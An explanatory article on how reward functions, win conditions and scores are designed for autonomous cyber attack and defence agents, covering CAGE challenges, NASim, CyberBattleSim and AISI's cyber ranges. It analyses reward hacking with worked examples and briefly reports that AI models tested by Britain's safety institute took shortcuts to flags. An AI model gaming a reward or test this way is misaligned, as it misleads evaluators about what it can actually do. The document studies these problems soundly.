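# Reward functions and win conditions for autonomous cyber agents

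## How a security goal becomes a number

An autonomous cyber agent is a program that attacks or defends a computer network without a person directing each step. Researchers call the attacker the red agent and the defender the blue agent. A red agent might scan for machines, exploit a weakness in one, and use that machine to reach another. A blue agent might investigate an alert, set up a decoy service, or wipe a machine and return it to a clean state. The main method for building blue agents is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number after each one, and over many trials learns to choose the actions that bring higher numbers. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea back to B. F. Skinner's rats, which learned to repeat behaviour that brought them food or water.

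A security team can state its goal as keeping intruders out and services running, but a learning agent has only a numerical reward to guide it. The designer therefore has to turn the goal into a formula for that reward. The agent will optimize that formula, including the parts the designer chose without much thought.

### Agents, gyms and episodes

Reinforcement learning takes many trials, and the early ones mostly go badly, so nobody runs them on a working company network against real intruders. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) explain in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that this is why almost all the evidence for learned defence comes from simulators and small testbeds. They know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. In 2023, Lohn and colleagues also found no operational deployment of autonomous cyber defence.

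The usual simulator is a gym, a software package that accepts an action from a learning program, computes what happens next and returns the result. A common beginner's example is a cart with a pole standing on it. The program sends "left" or "right", and the gym returns a reward along with the new position and velocity of the cart and the pole. A cyber gym simulates a network instead, and the actions are security operations.

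Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, give the formal version. The network is in some state $s$. The agent takes an action $a$, and the gym answers with an observation and a reward $r$. The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the probability with which it takes each action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, and the return from step $t$ onward is

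$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

Here $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty counts for about 37% as much if it arrives a hundred steps later. An action can bring a good immediate reward and still lead to a bad state, so the return matters more than any single reward. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists "confusing reward with value" first among practical pitfalls, where value is the return an agent can expect from a given state onward.

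Training proceeds in episodes. Each starts from an initial state and ends after a fixed number of steps or when some condition is met, such as a win or a loss. The gym then resets the network for the next episode.

The second CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) Challenge is a public competition in which entrants submit blue agents to defend a simulated company network. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) describes a network of 13 hosts in three subnets separated by firewalls, so the red agent has to work its way from the users' machines through the enterprise subnet to an operational server. The blue agent observes 52 bits, four for each host. It has 145 actions, which apply six basic kinds (sleep, monitor, analyse, remove, restore, decoy) to different targets. Restore resets a host to a clean state but interrupts its service while doing so.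 The paper's experiments used episodes of 100 steps.

The blue agent does not see the true state of the network, so a host can be under red control while its four bits show nothing wrong. The blue agent's environment is everything else in the simulation, including the red agent, which usually follows a fixed script, and often a set of green agents, which stand in for ordinary users. Hicks and colleagues give a typical reward function for such a gym: -2 when a host is compromised, -1 for restoring a host, and +0.1 for leaving things alone. The agent learns to maximize the sum of these rewards.

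### Reward, win condition and evaluation score

An agent's "score" can refer to any of three things. The reward function produces the numbers used in training. The win condition is the state or event that the designers record as success. The evaluation score is the number they use to compare agents after training. Sometimes a single quantity can serve all three purposes, but this is not guaranteed.

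C-CyberBattleSim's *Threat Models and Reward Function*, the documentation of a gym for training red agents, keeps the first two apart. Under its "control" goal the red agent should take over as many machines as it can, and the episode ends when it holds the highest privilege level on every controllable machine that it can reach from its starting point. That is the win condition. The reward is something else, a weighted sum of bonuses minus a weighted sum of penalties:

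$$R(o,a) = \sum_j w^B_j B_j(o,a) - \sum_k w^P_k P_k(o,a)$$

where $o$ is the current observation and the $w$ terms are weights. There are bonuses for discovering machines, for gaining privileges and for collecting data, and penalties for running into firewalls or scanning a closed port. A "winning episode reward" is one more item on the list. Whether the agent cares much about winning, as opposed to collecting bonuses on the way, depends on how large the designers made that item next to the others.

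A competition for attacking agents at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic also separates the evaluation score. According to AICA Challenge's *Evaluation methodology*, entrants get points for every correct step from the start to the goal. They lose points for failing to finish, misreporting results, repeating an action, getting caught, and sending many messages. The organisers then take a weighted average over episodes and subtract a penalty if the results vary too much. They publish this outline but withhold the weights so that entrants cannot tune an agent to the formula.

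*CAGE Challenge 4*, from TTCP (a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), ranks blue agents by their mean reward over 100 episodes of 500 steps each. Entrants can therefore train their agents on the quantity that decides the ranking. The organisers reserve the right to remove an agent whose makers gained an unfair advantage by exploiting some mechanism, which is useful only if an agent can score highly without playing well.

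Hicks and colleagues object to relying on average episode reward alone, because it shows how well the agent has optimised the reward function but not whether that function was any good. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. They want evaluators to look at the network itself and check how often red attacks, which hosts it attacks, and where the blue agent spends its actions. Bates and colleagues moved in this direction with a "ground truth score", the largest number of compromised machines at any point within a step or at its end. In many gyms, red moves before blue within each step. If blue cleans a machine before the step ends, the usual reward doesn't reflect the intrusion, but the ground truth score still counts it.

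The choice of measure matters even when everyone reports honestly. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that a performance metric for self-driving cars ranks all possible policies, and that different metrics typically rank them differently. A perfect learning algorithm would then find the policy that ranks highest on whichever metric it was given.

### Why a defender never finishes

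A red agent can have a natural end point, such as control of a particular server. A blue agent has no equivalent of checkmate, because someone can still attack a clean network later. As Bates and colleagues put it, "there is never a state where the defender can be definitively crowned the winner".

In CAGE Challenge 4, even if blue clears red out of every zone it defends, red keeps a foothold in an undefended contractor network and can try again from there. Blue starts each episode at zero and can only lose points, so the best possible score is zero, for 500 steps without a penalty.

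FlipIt, an older model from security theory, has the same character. In this game, which *QFlip* (2019) credits to van Dijk and colleagues, two players compete for control of one resource, such as a password or a cryptographic key. Either can retake it at any time, but each move subtracts from that player's score. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) restates the version in which both players move at regular intervals from random starting points, and neither knows who holds the resource until it moves. Suppose the defender moves twice as often as the attacker. Half of the intervals between defender moves then contain an attacker move, at a random point, after which the attacker holds the resource for half an interval on average. The attacker therefore has control a quarter of the time. The defender can reduce that share by moving more often, but each extra move subtracts from its score, and no finite rate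 reduces the share to zero as long as the attacker keeps moving.

The penalty for taking an action matters because a network exists for its users, and most of what a defender can do gets in their way. Lohn and colleagues imagine an agent whose only goal is to keep malware off all systems, and which does so by switching every system off. In CAGE Challenge 4, blue loses points when a green agent cannot do its work, which can happen when blue is restoring the machine. Hicks and colleagues describe the general goal as sustained operation, in which the system keeps meeting its users' demands while the hosts stay uncompromised.

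A gym resets the network after each training episode, but a real network keeps running. Hicks and colleagues point out that some attackers enter a network months or years before they act, and that a short fixed episode biases the agent towards short-term wins because nothing that happens after the last step affects the return. A blue agent that leaves a quiet intruder alone until the end of a 100-step episode may lose very little reward.

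### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and reward hacking

Even if defence means doing acceptably well at every moment, the designer still has to decide which steps to score. A dense reward gives a signal at most steps, usually by adding up many penalties and bonuses. The gym Yawning Titan, from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, has a dense reward function that, among other things, subtracts 1 point for restoring a machine and 10 for isolating one, and adds half a point for doing nothing. Bates and colleagues call these values arbitrary and found no clear justification for them.

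A sparse reward is non-zero in only a few states, which the designer chooses to express the goal. One example from Bates and colleagues is +1 for every step at which no machine is compromised, and 0 otherwise. "Sparse" describes how few states carry a reward, so an agent can still receive the reward often. One that defends well will collect the +1 at nearly every step, since the episode starts with a clean network. A reward of -1 only when every machine is compromised is also sparse, but a competent agent will rarely receive it. With sparse rewards, the designer doesn't have to decide the relative values of restoring and isolating a machine, but an untrained agent may have little to learn from.

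Either kind is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the term reward hacking for cases where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. This can happen without intent or a software bug. For example, an agent that switches off the network to keep it free of malware is following its reward function perfectly.

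### Two policies on one penalty table

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen under a penalty table that looks sensible. A network has one user host and one server, and an episode lasts ten steps. The penalty is 0.1 for each step at which red holds the user host, 1 for each step at which red holds the server, and 1 for each restore, because a restore interrupts someone's service. Penalties are not discounted.

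Under policy A, blue restores quickly. Red holds the user host for two steps and never reaches the server, and blue restores three times. Under policy B, blue leaves red on the user host for nine steps. Red also holds the server during one of those steps, and blue restores once.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compromised user-host steps | 2 | 9 |
| Compromised server steps | 0 | 1 |
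| Restores | 3 | 1 |
| Return on the penalty table | -3.2 | -2.9 |
| Compromised host-steps in total | 2 | 10 |
| Steps with a clean network | 8 | 1 |

Training on the penalty table favours B. Counting compromised host-steps favours A, which has 2 to B's 10, and so does counting clean steps, where A has 8 to B's 1. If the designers had chosen "red never takes the server" as their win condition, A would win and B would lose.

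The table's ranking may still be right. A interrupts service three times and B only once, so B might be the better defender at a site where an interruption is as bad as an intruder on the server. But whoever sets the penalties has to intend that equivalence. A ranks above B if the penalty for a restore is below 0.85, and a security team probably couldn't tell from its goal alone whether the penalty should be 1 or 0.8.

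The return here is a weighted count of events. Going from B to A removes seven compromised user-host steps and one compromised server step, and adds two restores. With the table's weights, that comes to 0.7 + 1 - 2 = -0.3. If the weight is 1 for any compromised host-step and 0 for a restore, the same change is worth +8. For any two sets of weights that are not proportional, some trade of this sort will raise one return and lower the other. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. For roughly the reason above, they prove that over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, or if the two order all policies identically. Dropping terms from the reward to make it narrower usually does not help.

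The theorem covers every possible policy, but training produces only one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that knowing a pair of rewards is hackable is not enough to tell whether the trained policy does good or harm. Comparing A and B shows that the penalty table can give a higher score to the defender that is worse by a given standard, but not whether a learning algorithm would learn B or some third policy that beats both.

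*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical test that compares the trained policy with a base policy. In its traffic example, the proxy is the average speed of all cars, and the trained vehicles block the on-ramps so that the motorway runs freely while the cars on the ramps stand still. This counts as reward hacking because the true reward is lower than under typical human driving. For a blue agent, the natural base policy would be the security team's existing response playbook. If the playbook performs like A on compromised host-steps, a trained agent that behaves like B has made things worse. If the playbook leaves red on the user host for all ten steps and on the server for five, the same agent is an improvement, and the designers might reasonably keep it while they debate how heavily to penalise a restore.

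## What counts as a successful attack

Attackers are easier to score than defenders because an attack can reach an endpoint. The designers choose a network state that an attacker would want, or an object that an agent could hardly obtain without succeeding, and a program checks for it. The check has to be simple because it may run thousands of times during training with nobody watching. Most checks therefore don't measure what the agent broke along the way, how much detectable activity it generated, or whether its access would be useful to a real intruder.

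### Hosts owned and services disrupted

The simplest measure is the number of machines the agent controls. CyberBattleSim, an open-source toolkit that Microsoft announced in *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021), simulates a company network in which attacking agents can learn. Microsoft's *Benchmark on baseline agent implementations* compares an agent that acts at random with others that learn from experience which actions earn rewards. It ranks them by "time to full ownership", the time each takes to capture the entire network. This measure favours speed and breadth, so an agent that sets off every alarm ranks above a quiet one that takes twice as long.

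C-CyberBattleSim, a gym derived from this toolkit, has two goals besides the control goal. Under "disruption", the agent should disable as much of the network as it can, and it wins when it has disrupted every machine that it can reach and stop. Under "discovery", it must find every reachable machine, collect the data on each and exfiltrate it. The disruption check counts a print server the same as a machine that people depend on, and the whole objective is damage that another scoring rule might penalise. The order of the attacks probably matters too, because shutting a machine down removes it from the network. An agent that still needs that machine to reach others would do well to leave it until last.

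C-CyberBattleSim's *POMDP Formulation* gives four optional rules for ending an episode, and the first one to apply ends it. An episode can end when the agent reaches its goal, when a defender stops the agent, when the agent reaches a fixed step limit, or when it reaches a step limit proportional to the size of the scenario.

The reward has nine kinds of bonus and eighteen kinds of penalty. Three bonuses depend on the machines that the agent owns, disables or discovers. Five are fixed amounts for collecting data, sending it out, gaining privileges, making a machine visible and evading a defence, and the last is for winning the episode. Twelve of the penalties are for pointless or impossible moves, such as capturing a machine that the agent already owns or looking for data where there is none. Two more apply when a firewall blocks an action. Another depends on how hard a vulnerability is to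 exploit, as rated by CVSS, the standard scheme for scoring vulnerabilities. One, unrelated to security, penalises distance in the learning program's internal representation to help training.

An agent trained with these rewards and penalties should become efficient, but it has less reason to become discreet. It loses points when a firewall blocks it or when it loses the episode, but it can lose to a defender only if the designers put one in the simulation. The list has no penalty for damaging machines outside the goal. It also undervalues lasting access, because it has no specific bonus for making control of a machine survive a reboot, yet the agent loses points for trying this twice on the same machine.

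### A named target

Many attackers want one particular server, so the number of machines compromised is a poor measure of their success. The Network Attack Simulator (NASim), a gym for training automated penetration testers, lets designers specify which machines matter. NASim's *Creating Custom Scenarios* describes a three-machine scenario called "tiny". Two of the machines are sensitive, and the agent receives 100 points for gaining root access, the highest privilege level, on either one. It loses 1 point for every scan, exploit attempt and privilege escalation, and it fails if it reaches the episode's 1,000-step limit.

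The exploit in "tiny" works 80% of the time and gives ordinary user access, after which the escalation to root always works. An agent loses one point per action, so taking a target within reach loses it $1/0.8 + 1 = 2.25$ points on average and earns it 100. An agent that takes both targets in 10 actions ends with 190 points. One that makes many mistakes and takes 100 actions still ends with 100, more than the 95 points a careful agent gets by taking one target in 5 actions and withdrawing.

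According to NASim's documentation, the cost of an exploit can represent anything the designers choose, including money, time or the traffic it generates, so they could use it to penalize noisy actions. But a penalty of 1 point per action is a weak model of detection, since a single careless action on a monitored network might end the whole operation. The penalty matters even less in the example from NASim's *Understanding Scenarios*, where each of two targets is worth 1,000 points and the largest penalty for a scan is 2.

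NASim also allows a negative value for a machine, and its documentation suggests this for a honeypot, a decoy meant to attract intruders. A designer could mark an out-of-scope machine in the same way. The agent could still gain by compromising that machine, though, if doing so lost it 50 points but opened the way to a target worth 100. The goal also needs careful wording. NASim's *A simple and fast simulator for remote network pen-testing* describes the goal of "tiny" as compromising "every host with a non-zero value", which works for "tiny" but would literally include the honeypot in a scenario that had one.

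Naming a target focuses the agent on the shortest route to it but doesn't show whether the access was worth having. In NASim, the agent earns its points when it gains root on the target server, regardless of what the server holds or how long a real intruder could have stayed there.

### When exploring pays more than arriving

An untrained agent may never find the named target by chance, so designers often add a bonus for each machine it discovers. In an example with invented numbers, the agent has 30 steps and loses 1 point for every action. Each scan finds one new machine, which earns a bonus of $b$, and there are always more to find. Taking the target earns 100 points and ends the episode. Reaching it takes 10 actions, none of which finds a new machine. Rewards are not discounted.

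Going straight for the target returns $100 - 10 = 90$. Scanning for 20 steps and then taking the target returns $20(b-1) + 90$. Scanning for all 30 steps and never attacking the target returns $30(b-1)$.

| Bonus per machine | Straight to the target | Scan, then target | Scan only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 90 | 110 | 30 |
| 5 | 90 | 170 | 120 |
| 12 | 90 | 310 | 330 |

Once the bonus exceeds the penalty for a scan, the best policy is to delay attacking the target until the last possible moment. With a bonus above 4 points, an agent that never attacks the target outscores one that goes straight to it. Above 10 points, the best policy is to ignore the target, because scanning for the final 10 steps earns more than the 90 points from attacking it.

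The agent delays because taking the target ends the episode. If the episode ran to step 30 regardless, the agent could take the target first and scan afterwards for the same return. Discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$ helps only a little, raising the bonus at which delay starts to increase the return from 1 to about 1.8. C-CyberBattleSim has both a discovery coefficient and a winning bonus, so anyone who sets its weights faces the same trade-off. A designer who looks only at the return might mistake the agent that scores 330 in the bottom row for a very good attacker.

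### Flags and proofs of vulnerability

Language-model agents mostly work with real tools on real or virtual machines, where no simulator tracks which hosts the agent controls. Evaluators often plant a flag instead, a secret string that the agent should be able to read only after a successful attack. The format comes from capture-the-flag (CTF) contests between human teams. Evaluators compare the string the agent submits with the flag, and a guess is very unlikely to match.

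CAI, an agent developed by Alias Robotics, scored highly in the Dragos OT CTF of October 2025, a 48-hour contest about industrial control systems with more than 1,000 teams. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Alias Robotics employees, reports that CAI solved 32 of the 34 challenges. It held first place between hours 7 and 8 and finished sixth, after its makers had paused it at hour 24. People fetched the challenges, submitted the flags and gave the agent minor hints, so it was not fully autonomous. It also took every official hint, and its published total of 18,900 points leaves out the deductions for them.

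The headline claim is that CAI reached 10,000 points 37% faster than the average of the top five human teams, at 1,846 points an hour. But one of those teams reached that mark at only 491 points an hour, and excluding it reduces the advantage to about 18%. CAI was 3% faster than the fastest human team. The result is therefore better evidence that CAI was as fast as the best human teams on the first day than that it had a large lead.

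A flag proves that somebody obtained the string, but how much skill that took depends on where the organisers put it. In the contest, one 400-point flag sat in a file as readable text, and CAI found it in about ninety seconds. Almost half of CAI's points came from forensics and analysing recorded network traffic, which is the work of someone investigating an attack. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues themselves point out that contest challenges have known solutions and that mistakes have no real consequences, neither of which is true on an industrial site. A correct string also doesn't show how the agent obtained it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that models took shortcuts to flags.

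A flag can also serve as a reward for training, because a program can check it without a human judge. In the simplest version, the model receives 1 for submitting the right string and 0 otherwise. Its expected return then equals its probability of solving the task, and training favours whatever raises that probability. The reward doesn't depend on whether the attempt set off alarms or how close a failed attempt came to the flag.

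This reward provides little training signal on hard tasks. Suppose a model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts and the algorithm compares 16 attempts at a time. In about 98% of those batches, every attempt earns 0, so the algorithm has no basis for preferring one over another. Rewarding partial progress would fix that, but it risks recreating the agent that scans forever.

A proof of vulnerability tests for a software flaw more directly than a flag does. The agent submits an input that should cause a checkable effect, such as a controlled crash, and a referee runs it to see whether the effect occurs. The Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between automated systems, used this method. Unlike a flag capture, the result doesn't depend on the flag staying secret. But a crash in a test copy of a program is weak evidence that an attacker could reach that program on a defended network or gain anything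 from crashing it. A contest that rewards each accepted proof also favours flaws that are quick to demonstrate.

### Finishing the attack or getting part of the way

Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* why the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, moved beyond public flag challenges. These challenges lacked realism and complexity and represented defensive monitoring poorly, so AISI began to build cyber ranges, which are whole networks where an agent has to chain many steps together.

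AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnets. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps fall into nine milestones, and the final objective is to extract sensitive data from a protected internal database. An evaluator can therefore report how often a model finishes the attack or how far it gets.

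In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported both the completion rate and the average number of steps completed. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts (30%), and it completed 22 steps (69%) on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, never finished the range but averaged 16 steps (50%). The gap between the two models looks much smaller when measured by steps than by completions.

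Most of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 came from the attempts it completed. Its ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or about 220 in total. The three complete attempts account for 96 of those steps, which leaves about 124 for the seven failed attempts, or nearly 18 each. That is only about two steps more than Opus 4.6's overall average.

Completions are the better measure of the threat of data theft, because an intruder who completes 31 steps but never reaches the database has not stolen the data. But every model before Mythos Preview had a completion rate of zero, so only the step count could show that some were getting closer. Completion rates from ten attempts are also imprecise. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier version. If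 both versions had the same underlying completion rate, a little under half, their results would still differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. The newer version was also the first model to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and this is better evidence of improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and in 3 of 10 according to AISI's May post.

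Because the steps come in a fixed order, a step count cannot show whether an agent that got stuck could have completed later steps. The earlier version of Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections, so its score was no evidence either way about its skill with industrial systems. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from this whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long operation going.

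*CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark from the security company Irregular, uses attack trees to handle branching attacks. An attack tree records which steps depend on which others, so an evaluator can accept more than one sequence of steps. But someone has to draw the tree in advance, so a model that finds an unanticipated route may get no credit for its intermediate steps.

AISI has since built a range where that problem is hard to avoid. "Zero Energy" has stronger security than The Last Ones and, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no deliberately planted route to compromise. The win condition is a single object, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes as the stored, scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research part of the network. AISI tested three OpenAI models with their safeguards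 switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that this model had nearly completed The Last Ones in AISI's July results, so a high step count on one range did not lead to a win on a harder one.

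Checking only for the password also hid a mistake in the set-up. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, and the runs still counted as wins. The runs therefore show what the two models can do from inside the network, but not that they could have got there. AISI plans to test starts from inside and outside the network separately. Help Net Security also reports AISI's caveat that the goal was narrow. The password would give an intruder control of the research systems, but the agent did not have to use it to pass the check.

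Stealth is the largest omission in all of these results. Triggering alerts doesn't lower a model's score on The Last Ones, so the scoring favours persistence, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached its 100-million-token limit. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no team to respond to an intrusion. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that relevant tests now probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests cost more to build, and the attacker's score depends partly on how good the defenders are.

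## How defenders are scored: penalty tables and the trade-offs in them

A defender has no flag to capture, so most cyber gyms score it with a list of penalties. At each step, blue loses points for machines that red controls, work that users cannot do, or disruption that its own actions cause. Adding these penalties puts very different events on one scale, so the list sets how much each event counts relative to the others. Designers seldom state these ratios, but anyone can find them by dividing one penalty by another.

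### Yawning Titan

Yawning Titan represents a network as a graph of machines, each with a vulnerability score. Bates and colleagues list the main terms of its reward function, which also has other conditions.

| Action or state | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Do nothing | +0.5 |
| Scan the network, or reconnect a machine | 0 |
| Reduce a machine's vulnerability, or make it safe | -0.5 |
| Restore a machine | -1 |
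| Add a deceptive machine | -8 |
| Isolate a machine | -10 |
| Vulnerability falls | +4 × the reduction |
| More than 30% of machines compromised | -1 per compromised machine |

Isolating one machine carries the same penalty as restoring ten. Adding a decoy machine carries the same penalty as restoring eight, which is odd because a decoy, unlike a restore, interrupts nobody's work. Perhaps the designers were accounting for the expense of setting up a decoy.

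The 30% threshold probably matters more than any single penalty. In a network of ten machines, red can hold three without blue being penalized, and blue earns half a point for every step on which it does nothing about them. If red takes a fourth machine, blue loses 4 points per step, and restoring one machine removes the whole loss. A well-trained agent should therefore leave three machines to the intruder and try to keep it from holding a fourth. In a network of 50 machines, red can hold 15 before blue is penalized.

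### CAGE Challenge 2

The list in CAGE Challenge 2 is shorter and has no free allowance. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, the organisers' account of the competition, give blue's reward at each step as

$$R = -0.1\,(H - 1) - S - B - 10\,I$$

where $H$ is the number of ordinary hosts on which red has root access and $S$ is the number of servers on which it does. $B$ is 1 if blue restores a machine on that step, and $I$ is 1 if red "impacts" the operational server, meaning that it disrupts the service there. The formula subtracts 1 from $H$ because red starts every episode with root on one user host, from which blue cannot evict it. The best possible reward is zero.

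Blue loses no points while red has only lower-level access to a host. Red usually gains that access first, by exploiting a service, and then escalates to root, which always works unless blue removes it in time. Blue's remove action evicts an intruder who has not yet escalated, and it carries no penalty. Once red has root, only a restore works, and that carries a penalty of 1. A defender that removed every intruder before it escalated would lose no points.

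A slower defender has to decide when a restore is worth its 1-point penalty. Blue loses 0.1 points per step for a compromised user host, so restoring one is worthwhile only if it prevents at least ten compromised steps. On a server, preventing one compromised step offsets the penalty. If red holds the operational server and impacts it at every step, blue loses 11 points per step, so a restore that stops this for a single step gains a net 10 points.

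Blue often doesn't know whether red is on a host, and the same penalties determine how likely that must be before blue should act. Let $p$ be the probability that red has root on the host, $c$ the loss per step if it does, and $n$ the number of steps for which a restore would keep red off. Restoring is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents, $p\,c\,n$, is greater than the restore penalty of 1.

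| What red holds | Loss per step | Break-even if red is certainly there | Break-even if the chance is 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User host | 0.1 | 10 steps | 50 steps |
| Server | 1 | 1 step | 5 steps |
| Operational server, impacted at every step | 11 | Under 1 step | Under 1 step |

A one-in-eleven chance that the operational server is compromised is enough to justify wiping and restoring it, even if the benefit lasts only one step. For a user host with a 20% chance of being compromised, the benefit would have to last 50 steps, which is half of the longest episode in the competition. Episodes ran for 30, 50 or 100 steps.

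Whether restoring a host is worthwhile also depends on how many steps remain in the episode. With nine steps left, no user host is worth restoring for its own sake, however certain blue is that it is compromised. Discounting has a smaller effect. The discount factor of 0.99 that Bates and colleagues used in training raises the break-even point for a user host from ten steps to eleven.

These calculations treat each host in isolation, which undervalues restoring user hosts. Red reaches the servers through the user subnet, so a restore that delays its arrival there by just one step makes up for its own penalty. The defender should therefore restore a user host that red is using to reach the servers, but may ignore one that gives red no route to them. A good learning algorithm can learn this distinction from the returns without an explicit rule in the reward.

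The penalty for restoring is the same for every machine, and this part of the formula is harder to defend. Wiping a receptionist's computer carries a penalty of 1, and so does wiping the operational server, even though many more people may depend on the server. Hicks and colleagues use almost the same example to show the unintended equivalences that a reward function can create. Blue also loses 10 if red interrupts the operational server, but only 1 if blue interrupts it. An attacker's disruption could well be worse than a planned restart, but these penalties treat it as exactly ten times worse.

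A total score doesn't show which of these trade-offs an agent made. Against "B-line", an attacker that knows the network and heads straight for the operational server, one of the strongest entries averaged about -14 over 100 steps. It could have reached that total with 14 restores, with servers under red control for a combined 14 steps, with user hosts compromised for a combined 140 steps, or with one impact and four restores. Kiely and colleagues found that even entries built with the same class of algorithm had learned different strategies, and that blue's strategy also varied with the attacker.

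The simulator did not always compute the published formula. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) report in *CybORG++* that only certain types of exploit reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised host in the original code. If red got in some other way, the penalty for leaving it there could drop to zero, and so would the value of a restore. They released a corrected version along with MiniCAGE, a faster reimplementation. Results from the original code may partly reflect which exploits triggered the penalty.

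### CAGE Challenge 4

The fourth challenge ties most of blue's losses to simulated users. A team of five blue agents defends a military base and its headquarters. TTCP assigns penalties when a user's work on their own machine fails, when a user cannot reach a service, and when red does harm, either by using its impact action or because a user reaches a service that red has compromised.

The size of each penalty depends on the network zone and the mission phase. In Phase 1, every mission has the same low priority. In Phase 2A, the mission in Deployed Network A takes priority, and in Phase 2B, the mission in Deployed Network B does. Each deployed network has a restricted zone and an operational zone. The table gives the points blue loses for failed local work, failed access to a service, and red impact or access, in that order.

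| Zone | Phase 1 | Phase 2A | Phase 2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headquarters | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 |
| Contractor network | 0 / 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Restricted Zone A | 1 / 3 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 3 / 3 |
| Operational Zone A | 1 / 1 / 1 | 10 / 0 / 10 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Restricted Zone B | 1 / 3 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 |
| Operational Zone B | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 10 / 0 / 10 |
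| Internet | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

Blue's best decision can depend on the phase. Suppose blue suspects that a service in Restricted Zone A is compromised and could block users from reaching it. In Phase 1, the penalty is 3 points for each blocked attempt and 1 point for each time a user reaches a compromised service. Counting only these two penalties, blocking is always worse, even if blue is certain of the compromise. In Phase 2A, the penalties are 1 point for a blocked attempt and 3 for reaching a compromised service, so blocking has the lower expected penalty once the chance of compromise exceeds a third.

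During an operational zone's own mission, the defender loses 10 points for each piece of local work that fails there, the same as for a red impact, but none for failed access to a service. The mission's communication policy cuts the zone off from every other network, so it makes sense to have no penalty for failing to reach outside services. But the policy still allows connections within the zone, and failures of those appear to go unpenalized too.

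The tables list no separate penalty for restoring a machine, but blue still loses points for any work the restore interrupts. Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, note that blue is penalized for a blocked user whether red or blue did the blocking. A restore takes five steps. If the machine's user tries to do local work on all five, blue loses 5 points in Operational Zone A during Phase 1 and 50 during Phase 2A. An agent that learned this well would clean the zone before the mission began. It would also learn that restoring a server loses more points than restoring a laptop, because users on other machines lose access too. These differences remove much of the false equivalence in CAGE Challenge 2.

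Penalizing interrupted work also gives blue a reason not to wipe and restore every machine that raises an alert. Users' actions trigger a false alert 1% of the time. The largest possible zone has 16 machines with a user on each, so it would produce about one false alert every six steps if all the users were active. An agent that answered each one with a five-step restore would spend around 80% of its time on false alerts.

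Some of the penalties are still puzzling. The highest in Phase 1, at 5 points, apply to the undefended contractor network, where Blue can do little to prevent losses except control the traffic between that network and its own zones. The penalties in the two mission phases also don't mirror each other, as they should. When Network A has priority, Blue loses 1 point for each instance of failed access or red activity in Restricted Zone B. When Network B has priority, it loses 3 points for each of the same events in Restricted Zone A. TTCP describes every other mission in both phases as having the same low priority, so the difference looks more like an oversight than a judgement about Zone A.

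### Do any of these rates have a justification?

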